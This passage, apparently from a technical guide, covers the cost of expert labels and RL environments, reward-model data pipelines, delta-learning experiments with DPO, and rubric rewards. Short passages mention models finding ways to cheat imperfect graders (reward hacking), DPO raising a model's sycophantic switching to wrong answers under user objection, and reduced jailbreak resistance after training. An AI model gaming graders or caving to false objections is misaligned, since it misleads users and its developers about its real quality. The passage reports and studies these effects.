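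Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), expects demand for specialists to keep growing, arguing in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more capable models need more specialised knowledge. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Mercor's growth fits his argument, but we can't tell from its revenue whether each label has become more expensive or developers are buying more of them.

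### Paying experts to write tasks

When an expert writes a task with an automatic grader, the grader can score every rollout on that task, whereas an expert's label applies to only one answer. Developers therefore buy reinforcement learning environments, which are software in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in an environment has an instruction, such as to build a table of revenue by region, and a grader that checks the result.

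Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use these environments. They gather the following prices:

- Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.
- A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000.
- Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.
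- A customer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

Mechanize, one of the companies in this market, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. A $200 task with a broken grader could waste that computation, which costs twelve times as much as the task. At these rates, spending a few hundred dollars more to check a task is easy to justify.

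Several interviewees described quality control as the main limit on growth. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Graders need many rounds of testing before models stop finding ways to cheat. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so the builder may need another annotator to try solving it without seeing the solution. These checks add hours and reviewers to the budget, as a second opinion on a label does.

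The prices are informed estimates, since the interviewees mostly sell or use environments and half of them answered only in writing. But the founder's view on finding experts qualifies the usual claim that they are scarce. There may be enough qualified physicists but too few people who can tell whether the physicists' work is careful.

#### When working conditions affect the labels

One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors aren't "just using LLMs". A contractor who does this can finish more tasks with the same effort, while the developer pays expert rates for answers that came from an LLM.

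Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do this work after a full-time job. Someone who reads difficult answers late in the evening will probably make more mistakes. Copying from a language model is likely to do more harm than tiredness, because many contractors would then make the same mistakes.

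### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang, who also tested training on wrong answer keys, estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They compared the combined revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the cost of training six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B.

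They support this with two smaller cases whose developers published both the amount of data and the cost of computation. In both cases, they assume a human-made training item costs $100.

| Model | Training items | Data at $100 each | Compute | Data ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 |

The $100 is a guess at what human labelling would have cost, and some developers take their data from another model instead. Zhu and Kang point out that even if $100 is ten times too high, data would still cost about 3 and 17 times as much as compute.

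A bigger problem is that these runs used very little compute per item, about $3.57 for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. If compute costs $2,400 per task, as Mechanize estimates, and data costs $200 to $2,000 per task, the result reverses, and data costs between 8% and 83% as much as compute.

The main estimate counts only the final training run of each model. Developers also use compute for experiments, for generating data and for runs they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on final training runs. If the other developers had a similar split, Zhu and Kang's ratio would fall from 3.1 to 0.31. Their data figure, by contrast, covers the labelling companies' revenue for the whole year, including work for experiments and for customers other than the six developers. It leaves out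 annotators whom the developers employ directly, and counting them would raise the ratio.

Anthropic's expenses give a rough upper limit on its spending on human data. In Epoch AI's breakdown, which relies on reporting by The Information, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for salaries, data and everything else. Even if all of this had gone on human data, it would have been only 71% of the spending on research and development compute.

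Estimates of what developers actually spend on data are much lower than that. Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025) cites a TIME investigation that put the figure at roughly $1 billion a year for each major developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* says OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, so data would add about 11% to that bill. An internal OpenAI forecast in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts the cost of acquiring training data at only $500 million, though it is unclear which year the forecast covers.

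Figures for 2026 also suggest that AI developers spend more on training compute than on expert annotation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports, from the company's stock market filing, that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of the year. Mercor received $614 million from all its customers in the same months. Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, but Mercor's entire revenue would exceed the training portion only if training made up less than 7% of the total.

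Zhu and Kang also expected labelling costs to keep growing faster than compute costs. They found that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, mostly because of Mercor's rise from almost nothing, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. More recently, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Mercor's growth of 70% is well below both, though Mercor is only one supplier.

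The largest developers therefore almost certainly spend more on compute than on human data. Zhu and Kang's ratio is a better guide for a small team that trains an existing model on a few hundred or a few thousand items. Such a team could easily spend more on good labels than on everything else.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 extends human labels

One way to reduce the cost is to have people label a small set and use those labels to guide automated annotation of a much larger one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this with SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs. The pairs came from more than 40 public sources and already had labels, many of them from language models, so the task was to find out which labels to trust.

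The work began with about a million pairs, over eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. People check a small set of pairs with the help of these notes. They have to use a search engine for factual claims and have an LLM run any code. They may consult language models but must make the final decision themselves. Their labels are the "gold" data.
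3. Language models label more pairs, which become the "silver" data. A reward model trains on the silver pairs, and the gold pairs show where it goes wrong.
4. A search program looks for unchecked pairs that resemble the gold ones, especially those that the reward model got wrong.
5. Several language models label the pairs it finds, after reading similar gold examples. Each model judges a pair several times, with the answers in random order, and the developers combine the votes.

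The search in step 4 uses a simple rule. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people preferred, the number of similar pairs to fetch is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5\end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model prefers the wrong answer, with $p = 0.3$, the program fetches eight similar pairs. It fetches four if $p$ is 0.6 and one if $p$ is 0.95. Human labels therefore direct the machine labelling towards the reward model's weak spots.

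Liu and colleagues then filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human involvement, using two filters. The first kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its existing label, and otherwise sent it to the language models for a decision. The second used a separate reward model trained only on the gold data, and kept a pair if both this model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with the existing label. About 5 million pairs passed the second filter without any new labelling.

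26 million pairs remained. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The developers also trained a version on some of the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed, which raised the average to 88.6. Reversing random labels should have added little, so the pipeline had probably discarded many labels that were wrong.

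The gains were smaller where judging an answer takes a lot of reasoning. On JudgeBench, which uses pairs of answers to difficult questions, the 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 75.5 in the reasoning category and 78.6 in coding. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it gives a verdict, scored 89.8 and 100. The reward model scored slightly higher in mathematics, with 89.3 to o3-mini's 87.5.

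#### What the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues found that more data didn't help without checking. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked ones did not improve on the model they had started with. 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model.

In tests on the first round, filtering the pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points, so a human label can improve machine labels on other pairs, though by less than direct human checking.

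How the people worked mattered a great deal. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the notes from language models | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full instructions | 74.2 | +3.2 |

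The three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before this test, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels could also be due to chance. People who only read the two answers were hardly more useful than language models. Most of the benefit came from looking things up, running code and following detailed instructions.

Liu and colleagues' tests have limits that complicate the claim that human judgement is essential. The language models they tested did not have the human annotators' search engines and code tools, so part of the human advantage may come from the tools. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the models they used as judges may have been too weak, and language models have improved a lot since 2025. The tests covered only one of the eight rounds because repeating the whole process would have taken too long.

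### Chinese datasets with and without human labels

Two projects from 2025 made opposite choices for Chinese preference data, where good public datasets were scarce. CheemsPreference combines human and machine labels in much the same way as Skywork. People labelled a small set, a language model labelled a larger one, and a reward model trained on the human labels filtered the result. The team also built a test labelled entirely by people. Existing reward models did poorly on it, and the team concluded that large amounts of machine-labelled data don't fully capture what people prefer.

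COIG-P contains about a million Chinese preference pairs and uses no human labels. Fifteen language models wrote and scored the answers to its 92,000 prompts. Training on these pairs improved several Qwen models and others by 2% to 12% on AlignBench, a Chinese test of general helpfulness.

These findings are compatible because machine labels can improve a policy and still miss some of what people want. AlignBench also uses a language model as its judge, so it may favour the same kinds of responses that the labelling models rated highly. A test with human labels, like the one for CheemsPreference, can reveal differences between machine labels and human preferences.

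Developers accept this risk to save money. Labelling for Tülu 3 cost roughly $10,000, which would pay for about 20 answers in the physics project above.

### When the labelling model's mistakes carry over

A model can outperform the one that labelled its data if the labelling mistakes are scattered or a filter removes enough of them. Zhang and colleagues' process reward model, for example, outperformed the much larger judge that labelled its data. Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to get rid of, because the new model can learn the pattern.

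Suppose a language model labels 100,000 pairs. In nine tenths of them, it is wrong 2% of the time. In the other tenth, the worse answer is much longer, and the model labels it as better 62% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 62% = 8%.

An expert who rechecked 100 random pairs would agree with about 92 of the labels, so the dataset would look good. But in the group with long answers, $\alpha$ is 0.62, which makes the factor $1-2\alpha$ from the earlier discussion of label noise −0.24. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to prefer the worse answer in that group.

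Skywork's pipeline could let such labels through, since it keeps a pair when the best reward model agrees with the existing label. If a language model biased toward long answers wrote the label, and the reward model has the same bias, the pair passes without further review. The filter that uses the gold reward model offers some protection, but only against the kinds of mistakes that people caught in the gold data.

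It therefore makes sense for experts to check pairs where a shared bias is likely, such as those where the preferred answer is much longer, as well as a random sample. In the example, an expert who checked 100 pairs from the long-answer group would find about 62 wrong labels. This works only if the experts make their own judgements. If they secretly copy from a language model with the same bias, the gold labels will contain the same mistakes as the silver ones, and comparing the two won't reveal them.

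## The quality gap between chosen and rejected answers

Pairing a large model's answers with a small model's, as was done for Olmo 3, requires no judge, but it leaves open how good the chosen answer has to be. If it must be better than what the policy can already produce, developers have to pay for a stronger model or an expert. If it only has to be better than the rejected answer, two small models are enough, and a policy could learn from answers worse than its own.

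In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the quality gap between the two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a policy beyond the quality of the chosen answers, even when imitating those answers would make it worse.

### Learning from answers worse than the policy's own

The first test used the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings before training.

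| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote, since it already wrote more than three. Training it to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81.1. Reversing the pairs lowered it, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the direction of the comparison determined the effect. Such training can also go too far, because the pairs favoured more headings without setting a limit. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading.

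In the next experiment, the paired answers differed in general quality instead of headings. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model, so the training data contained no answers better than it could already write. Its average on eight benchmarks rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs instead again moved the score the other way, from 63.9 to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

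### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

Tülu 3's developers collected answers to about 271,000 prompts, many from models with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored the answers, at a labelling cost of $10,000. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen answer, and a lower-scoring one the rejected answer.

Geng and colleagues kept the original prompts and starting model, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one, without using a judge. When the chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

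| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 |

The best small pair matched the original data. However, Qwen2.5-3B is "weak" only on average. It averages 57.5 across the benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, but scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the starting model's score. The gain on MATH is therefore not evidence of learning from weaker answers. GSM8K gives better evidence because Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 66.2 there, almost ten points below the starting model, and training on its answers as the chosen ones still raised the policy's score by 3.8 points.

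Model size was a reasonable substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the best pairs. Relabelling those pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the size-based labels.

To find out how large the gap should be, one team made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but only up to the policy's own level.

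Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers came from models with 32 or 14 billion parameters. During training, the policy became less likely to write either answer. Geng and colleagues suggest that it was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than the policy's own.

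### Evidence that the chosen answer matters more

A month later, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using a starting model from the same Tülu 3 project. They ranked five answers to each prompt by reward model score, then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed. The table shows some of their results for prompts from UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge chat answers.

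| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Raising the quality of the rejected answers from worst to high, while keeping the best answers as the chosen ones, reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.9 points. Lowering the quality of the chosen answers from best to low, while keeping the worst answers as the rejected ones, reduced it by 10.7 points.

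In another test, Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the gap from that of the chosen answers' quality. Better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected answers raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

This is good evidence that the gap need not be as wide as possible, but it doesn't show that a policy can learn without a gap. Even the narrowest gap in this test was 1.34 points on the reward model's scale, so all the datasets may have been on the flat part of the curve that Geng and colleagues found.

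The evidence is also weaker for reasoning than for chat. On GSM8K, better chosen answers added 0.7 points in one comparison and 2.8 in the other, while widening the gap without changing the chosen answers added nothing. As with AlignBench, the chat scores may exaggerate the benefit if the judge has the same biases as the reward model that picked the "best" answers.

### How one formula fits both findings

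Pan and colleagues derive the policy that DPO would reach if it minimised its loss exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is how often answer $y$ appears among the chosen answers to prompt $x$, and $\pi_r$ is how often it appears among the rejected ones. The sign ∝ means the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

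The formula follows from counting pairs. Take any two answers, $a$ and $b$, and suppose the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently. The data then contains "$a$ over $b$" with frequency $\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)$ and "$b$ over $a$" with frequency $\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)$. The DPO loss is smallest when the difference between the answers' implicit scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies:

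$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}$$

This holds for every pair of answers if each answer's implicit score equals $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ plus a constant. Dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the formula.

If answers differ only in being right or wrong, the formula becomes a multiplication of odds, meaning the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. With $\beta = 1$:

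| | Weak answers over weaker ones | Good answers over the reference model's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% right, odds 4 | 80% right, odds 4 |
| Chosen answers | 60% right, odds 1.5 | 90% right, odds 9 |
| Rejected answers | 40% right, odds 0.67 | 80% right, odds 4 |
| Chosen odds ÷ rejected odds | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Trained policy | 4 × 2.25 = 9, or 90% right | 4 × 2.25 = 9, or 90% right |

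In the left column, the case that interests Geng and colleagues, both sources of answers are worse than the reference model, yet the policy ends up better than all three. In the right column, the rejected answers come from the reference model itself, so $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the policy exactly matches the chosen distribution. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve.

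That limit depends on the special case. In the left column, the policy reaches 90% accuracy when the chosen answers are right 60% of the time. Even in the right column, setting $\beta$ to 0.5 would square the 2.25 and raise the policy's odds to 20.25, or about 95% accuracy.

The formula also gives the rejected answers more influence than Pan and colleagues suggest. They point out that two sets of rejected answers can lead to similar policies if the sets differ only in answers that are rare among the chosen ones. Suppose 80% of the reference model's answers to the counting problem are 47, which is correct, 18% are 53 and 2% are 8. Of the chosen answers, 90% are 47, 5% are 53 and 5% are 8. If 40% of the rejected answers are 47, 10% are 53 and 50% are 8, the policy's error rate falls from 20% to 4.9%. If the rejected set instead contains 50% 53 and 10% 8, so that it has more of the model's usual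 mistake, the error rate falls to 1.5%, less than a third as high.

#### Where the formula is too simple

Real training doesn't reach these numbers because it stops long before the minimum. According to Pan and colleagues, developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the factor of 2.25 would become $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300, and the policy at the minimum would be right 99.99% of the time.

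The formula also assumes unlimited data for each prompt and a model that can represent any distribution. The odds calculation further assumes that all right answers are alike and all wrong ones are alike. Real reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, and a particular text written by one model may be almost impossible for another to produce, which makes the ratio enormous.

Nor does the formula explain how training on some prompts improves answers to others. Geng and colleagues address this with a proof for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose parameters form a direction in space. A classifier's accuracy depends on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the ideal one. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels over another's moves its direction along the difference between the teachers. The student starts to improve if

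$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n$$

where $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ belong to the better and the worse teacher, and $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the left side is about 0.28 × 0.35, or 0.10. The right side is usually close to zero, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve this student.

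The assumption that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's is weak, because language models are trained on much the same text and often make the same mistakes.

### Other differences that training picks up

Preference training makes the policy more likely to produce whatever is more common among the chosen answers, whether or not it is an improvement. The pairs that matched Tülu 3's benchmark average also lowered the policy's average on six safety tests from 93.2 to 85.5, compared with 87.3 for the original Tülu 3 pairs. Most of the drop came from weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Although Qwen2.5-3B was treated as the better model, it is easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5-1.5B.

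*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect for a behavior that never appeared in the preference data: answering a factual question correctly, then switching to a wrong answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3, the rate of switching rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. In about half of the DPO pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B switches 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

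Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Yet only 4% of the full dataset was multi-turn conversations, and Blank and colleagues found no example in it of a model giving in to a false objection.

They then trained the model on 15 pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates, the same kind of log-ratio as in Pan and colleagues' formula, accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the difference between the teachers mattered more than the chosen teacher's behaviour alone.

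#### When the policy learns to recognise the author

Style can also give away which model wrote an answer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how easily. If a feature such as bold text appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, a program that looks only at that feature can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

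$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones contain bold text, bold text alone predicts which answer was chosen with 75% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. If the answers come from many models, the one that uses bold text most will sometimes write the rejected answer, so bold text becomes a weaker predictor.

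In one study's data, Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. For one pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K problems.

Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, with answers from many models and labels from an LLM judge, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When Curci and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from a single larger and a single smaller model, the average change over several such pairs of models was −0.1 points. The pattern was similar when they trained models from other families.

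They didn't remove the stylistic differences directly, so the cause isn't certain. Instead, they drew answers from nine models, still without a judge. Three of four policies then did better than with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8, but the judged data still gave much better results.

This contradicts Geng and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on answers from a single pair of models and got about the same score as with judged data (55.0 versus 54.8). Length may be part of the reason, since their chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so training did not reward length. But Curci and colleagues also got poor results from pairs of OLMo 2 models whose answers were about equally long. The studies used different generators and settings, and nobody has shown which difference matters. Until someone does,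 developers who rely on a single pair of models should compare the result with judged data on a small scale.

### The gap in reasoning data

*Olmo 3* turned to the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers because further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3-32B made its model worse. Training the model to prefer the same kind of reasoning over much weaker attempts by Qwen3-0.6B made it better.

Success with such pairs also depends on the training set-up. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs at first lowered the model's accuracy. This stopped happening when the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts. They had tuned those mechanisms for earlier stages of training.

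In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on preference pairs generated entirely by weaker models. Pairs from two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters, raised its average score on four benchmarks from 72.5 to 77.2.

The labels behind such gains were poor indicators of correctness. Exactly one response matched the answer key in only about a fifth of the pairs, and in those pairs the larger model was right about 66% of the time. The signal about correctness in these pairs was therefore a third as strong as with perfect labels, by the factor $1-2\alpha$ from the discussion of label noise. The policy may have learned mostly from other differences between the responses.

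A size difference between models wasn't always enough, either. Pairs from two ZeroSearch models, which learned to search with a simulated search engine, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a search task by 1.3 points. Mixing sources also didn't help as it had for Curci and colleagues. Joint training on pairs from three model families gave an average score of 74.9, about the same as the mean of the three separate runs. Sun and colleagues raised the average to 79.3 by training a small add-on to the model for each family and merging the add-ons.

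#### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, distinguish two meanings of the gap. One is the difference in ability between the models that write the chosen and rejected answers. The other is the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, where the weaker model may have written the better one. An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities: use of the given facts, overall strategy, step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before), accurate calculation and freedom from padding.

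In one experiment, Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, was trained on maths problems. The rejected answers all came from s1-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, while the chosen answers came from models ranging from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B. Across this range, the average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. As the gap widened, maths scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily.

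Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should make the gap between the models as large as possible. Their experiment can't establish this, because they kept the rejected answers the same, so widening the gap also meant improving the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues' explanation would fit the results equally well.

Training on all 16,500 pairs gave 60% on the harder maths benchmarks, and training on only the 5,000 with the largest gap in any one of the five qualities came within 0.65 points of that. Step coherence was the most consistent basis for selection, but it is hard to distinguish from strategy because the two shared 87% of their top 1,000 pairs. There was no comparison with 5,000 random pairs, so the selection itself may have contributed little. The Olmo 3 developers found that preference training often works best when it stops early, which would also favour a smaller set.

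### Why preferring wrong answers seemed to help

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the final answer has to be right. They took 3,500 maths problems, sampled right and wrong solutions from Nemotron-4B, and trained Nemotron-8B on all four combinations of right and wrong for the chosen and rejected answers. Its maths score before training was about 71.1%. It rose to 73.0% with right answers chosen over wrong ones and to 71.9% with wrong answers chosen over other wrong ones. The other two combinations scored in between, so even preferring wrong answers to right ones added at least 0.8 points.

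In Geng and colleagues' experiments, reversed pairs did harm. One possible reason for the difference is that their reversed pairs favoured a weaker model's answers, which were worse in many ways at once. Lee and colleagues drew both answers from the same model, so a wrong solution could still be the better-reasoned one. For example, a solution to the counting problem might find 33, 20 and 6 correctly but make a mistake in the final subtraction and answer 46. Preferring it to one that miscounts twice and still reaches the correct answer, 47, would reward the better reasoning.

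But this can explain a gain only if the wrong solutions were usually better reasoned than the right ones, which seems unlikely. In DPO, every pair starts with the same weight, so swapping its labels at first exactly reverses its effect on the model. Lee and colleagues used a very low learning rate, which probably kept the policy close to its starting point. Pairs that improve the policy in one order should therefore make it worse in the other. Gains in both orders would suggest that something other than the comparison was responsible.

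The way they chose the final model could have produced such gains. They kept the best-performing version from shortly before training levelled off, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the starting score even if training did not improve the model. They also sampled only one answer per problem on most of the benchmarks, which adds to the noise.

A control with random labels would help to settle this. Researchers could take the same pairs, randomly label one answer in each as chosen, and repeat the training several times with the same rule for picking the final model. If these runs also reached about 72%, the apparent benefit of preferring wrong answers would come from the procedure. If they stayed near 71.1%, the next test would be to use only pairs in which the right and wrong solutions have equal ratings for step coherence. If the gain from preferring wrong answers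 then disappeared, it would have come from better reasoning in the wrong solutions.

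## Rubrics as rewards for tasks without an answer key

The maths problems in those experiments had stored answers. For tasks without one, an expert writes a rubric, which lists the criteria for a prompt, once, and an LLM judge, here called the grader, checks every rollout against it.

### Grading a short medical answer

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A fever at that age can mean a serious infection, so the baby needs urgent medical care. The policy produces two answers:

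- A: "Fevers are common and usually pass. Offer feeds often, watch for trouble breathing or unusual sleepiness, and see a doctor if it lasts three days."
- B: "Take the baby to hospital now. At this age a fever can mean a serious infection."

The four criteria in the rubric below use the weights that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave to criteria labelled essential, important, optional and pitfall.

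| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent care now (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Names two warning signs (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests frequent feeds (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending aspirin (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

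Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Answer A scores (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9 = 0.66, and answer B scores (1.0 + 0.9)/2.9 = 0.66. GRPO would give them the same advantage, although following A could lead to the baby's death. With one more optional criterion that only A meets, such as dressing the baby lightly, A would score 0.69 and B 0.59.

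Some rubrics give faults a negative weight instead of rewarding their absence. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a toolkit for grading with rubrics, subtracts these penalties from the points earned and divides the result by the sum of the positive weights only. Both answers would then score 1.0/2.0 = 0.5. This change shifts and rescales every score for a prompt in the same way, so GRPO's advantages stay the same unless penalties push a score below zero, in which case the toolkit sets it to zero.

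The grader can also read the whole rubric and give one overall rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighing to the grader.

### What rubric rewards added

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini use reference answers to write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 40,000 medical and science prompts. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

Training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with training on GPT-4o-mini's ratings without a rubric. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPQA Diamond contains hard multiple-choice science questions. Overall ratings guided by the rubric worked better than the weighted sum. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

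A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians' rubrics already existed. In all five runs, the grader gave one overall rating.

| What the grader used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
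| A machine-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

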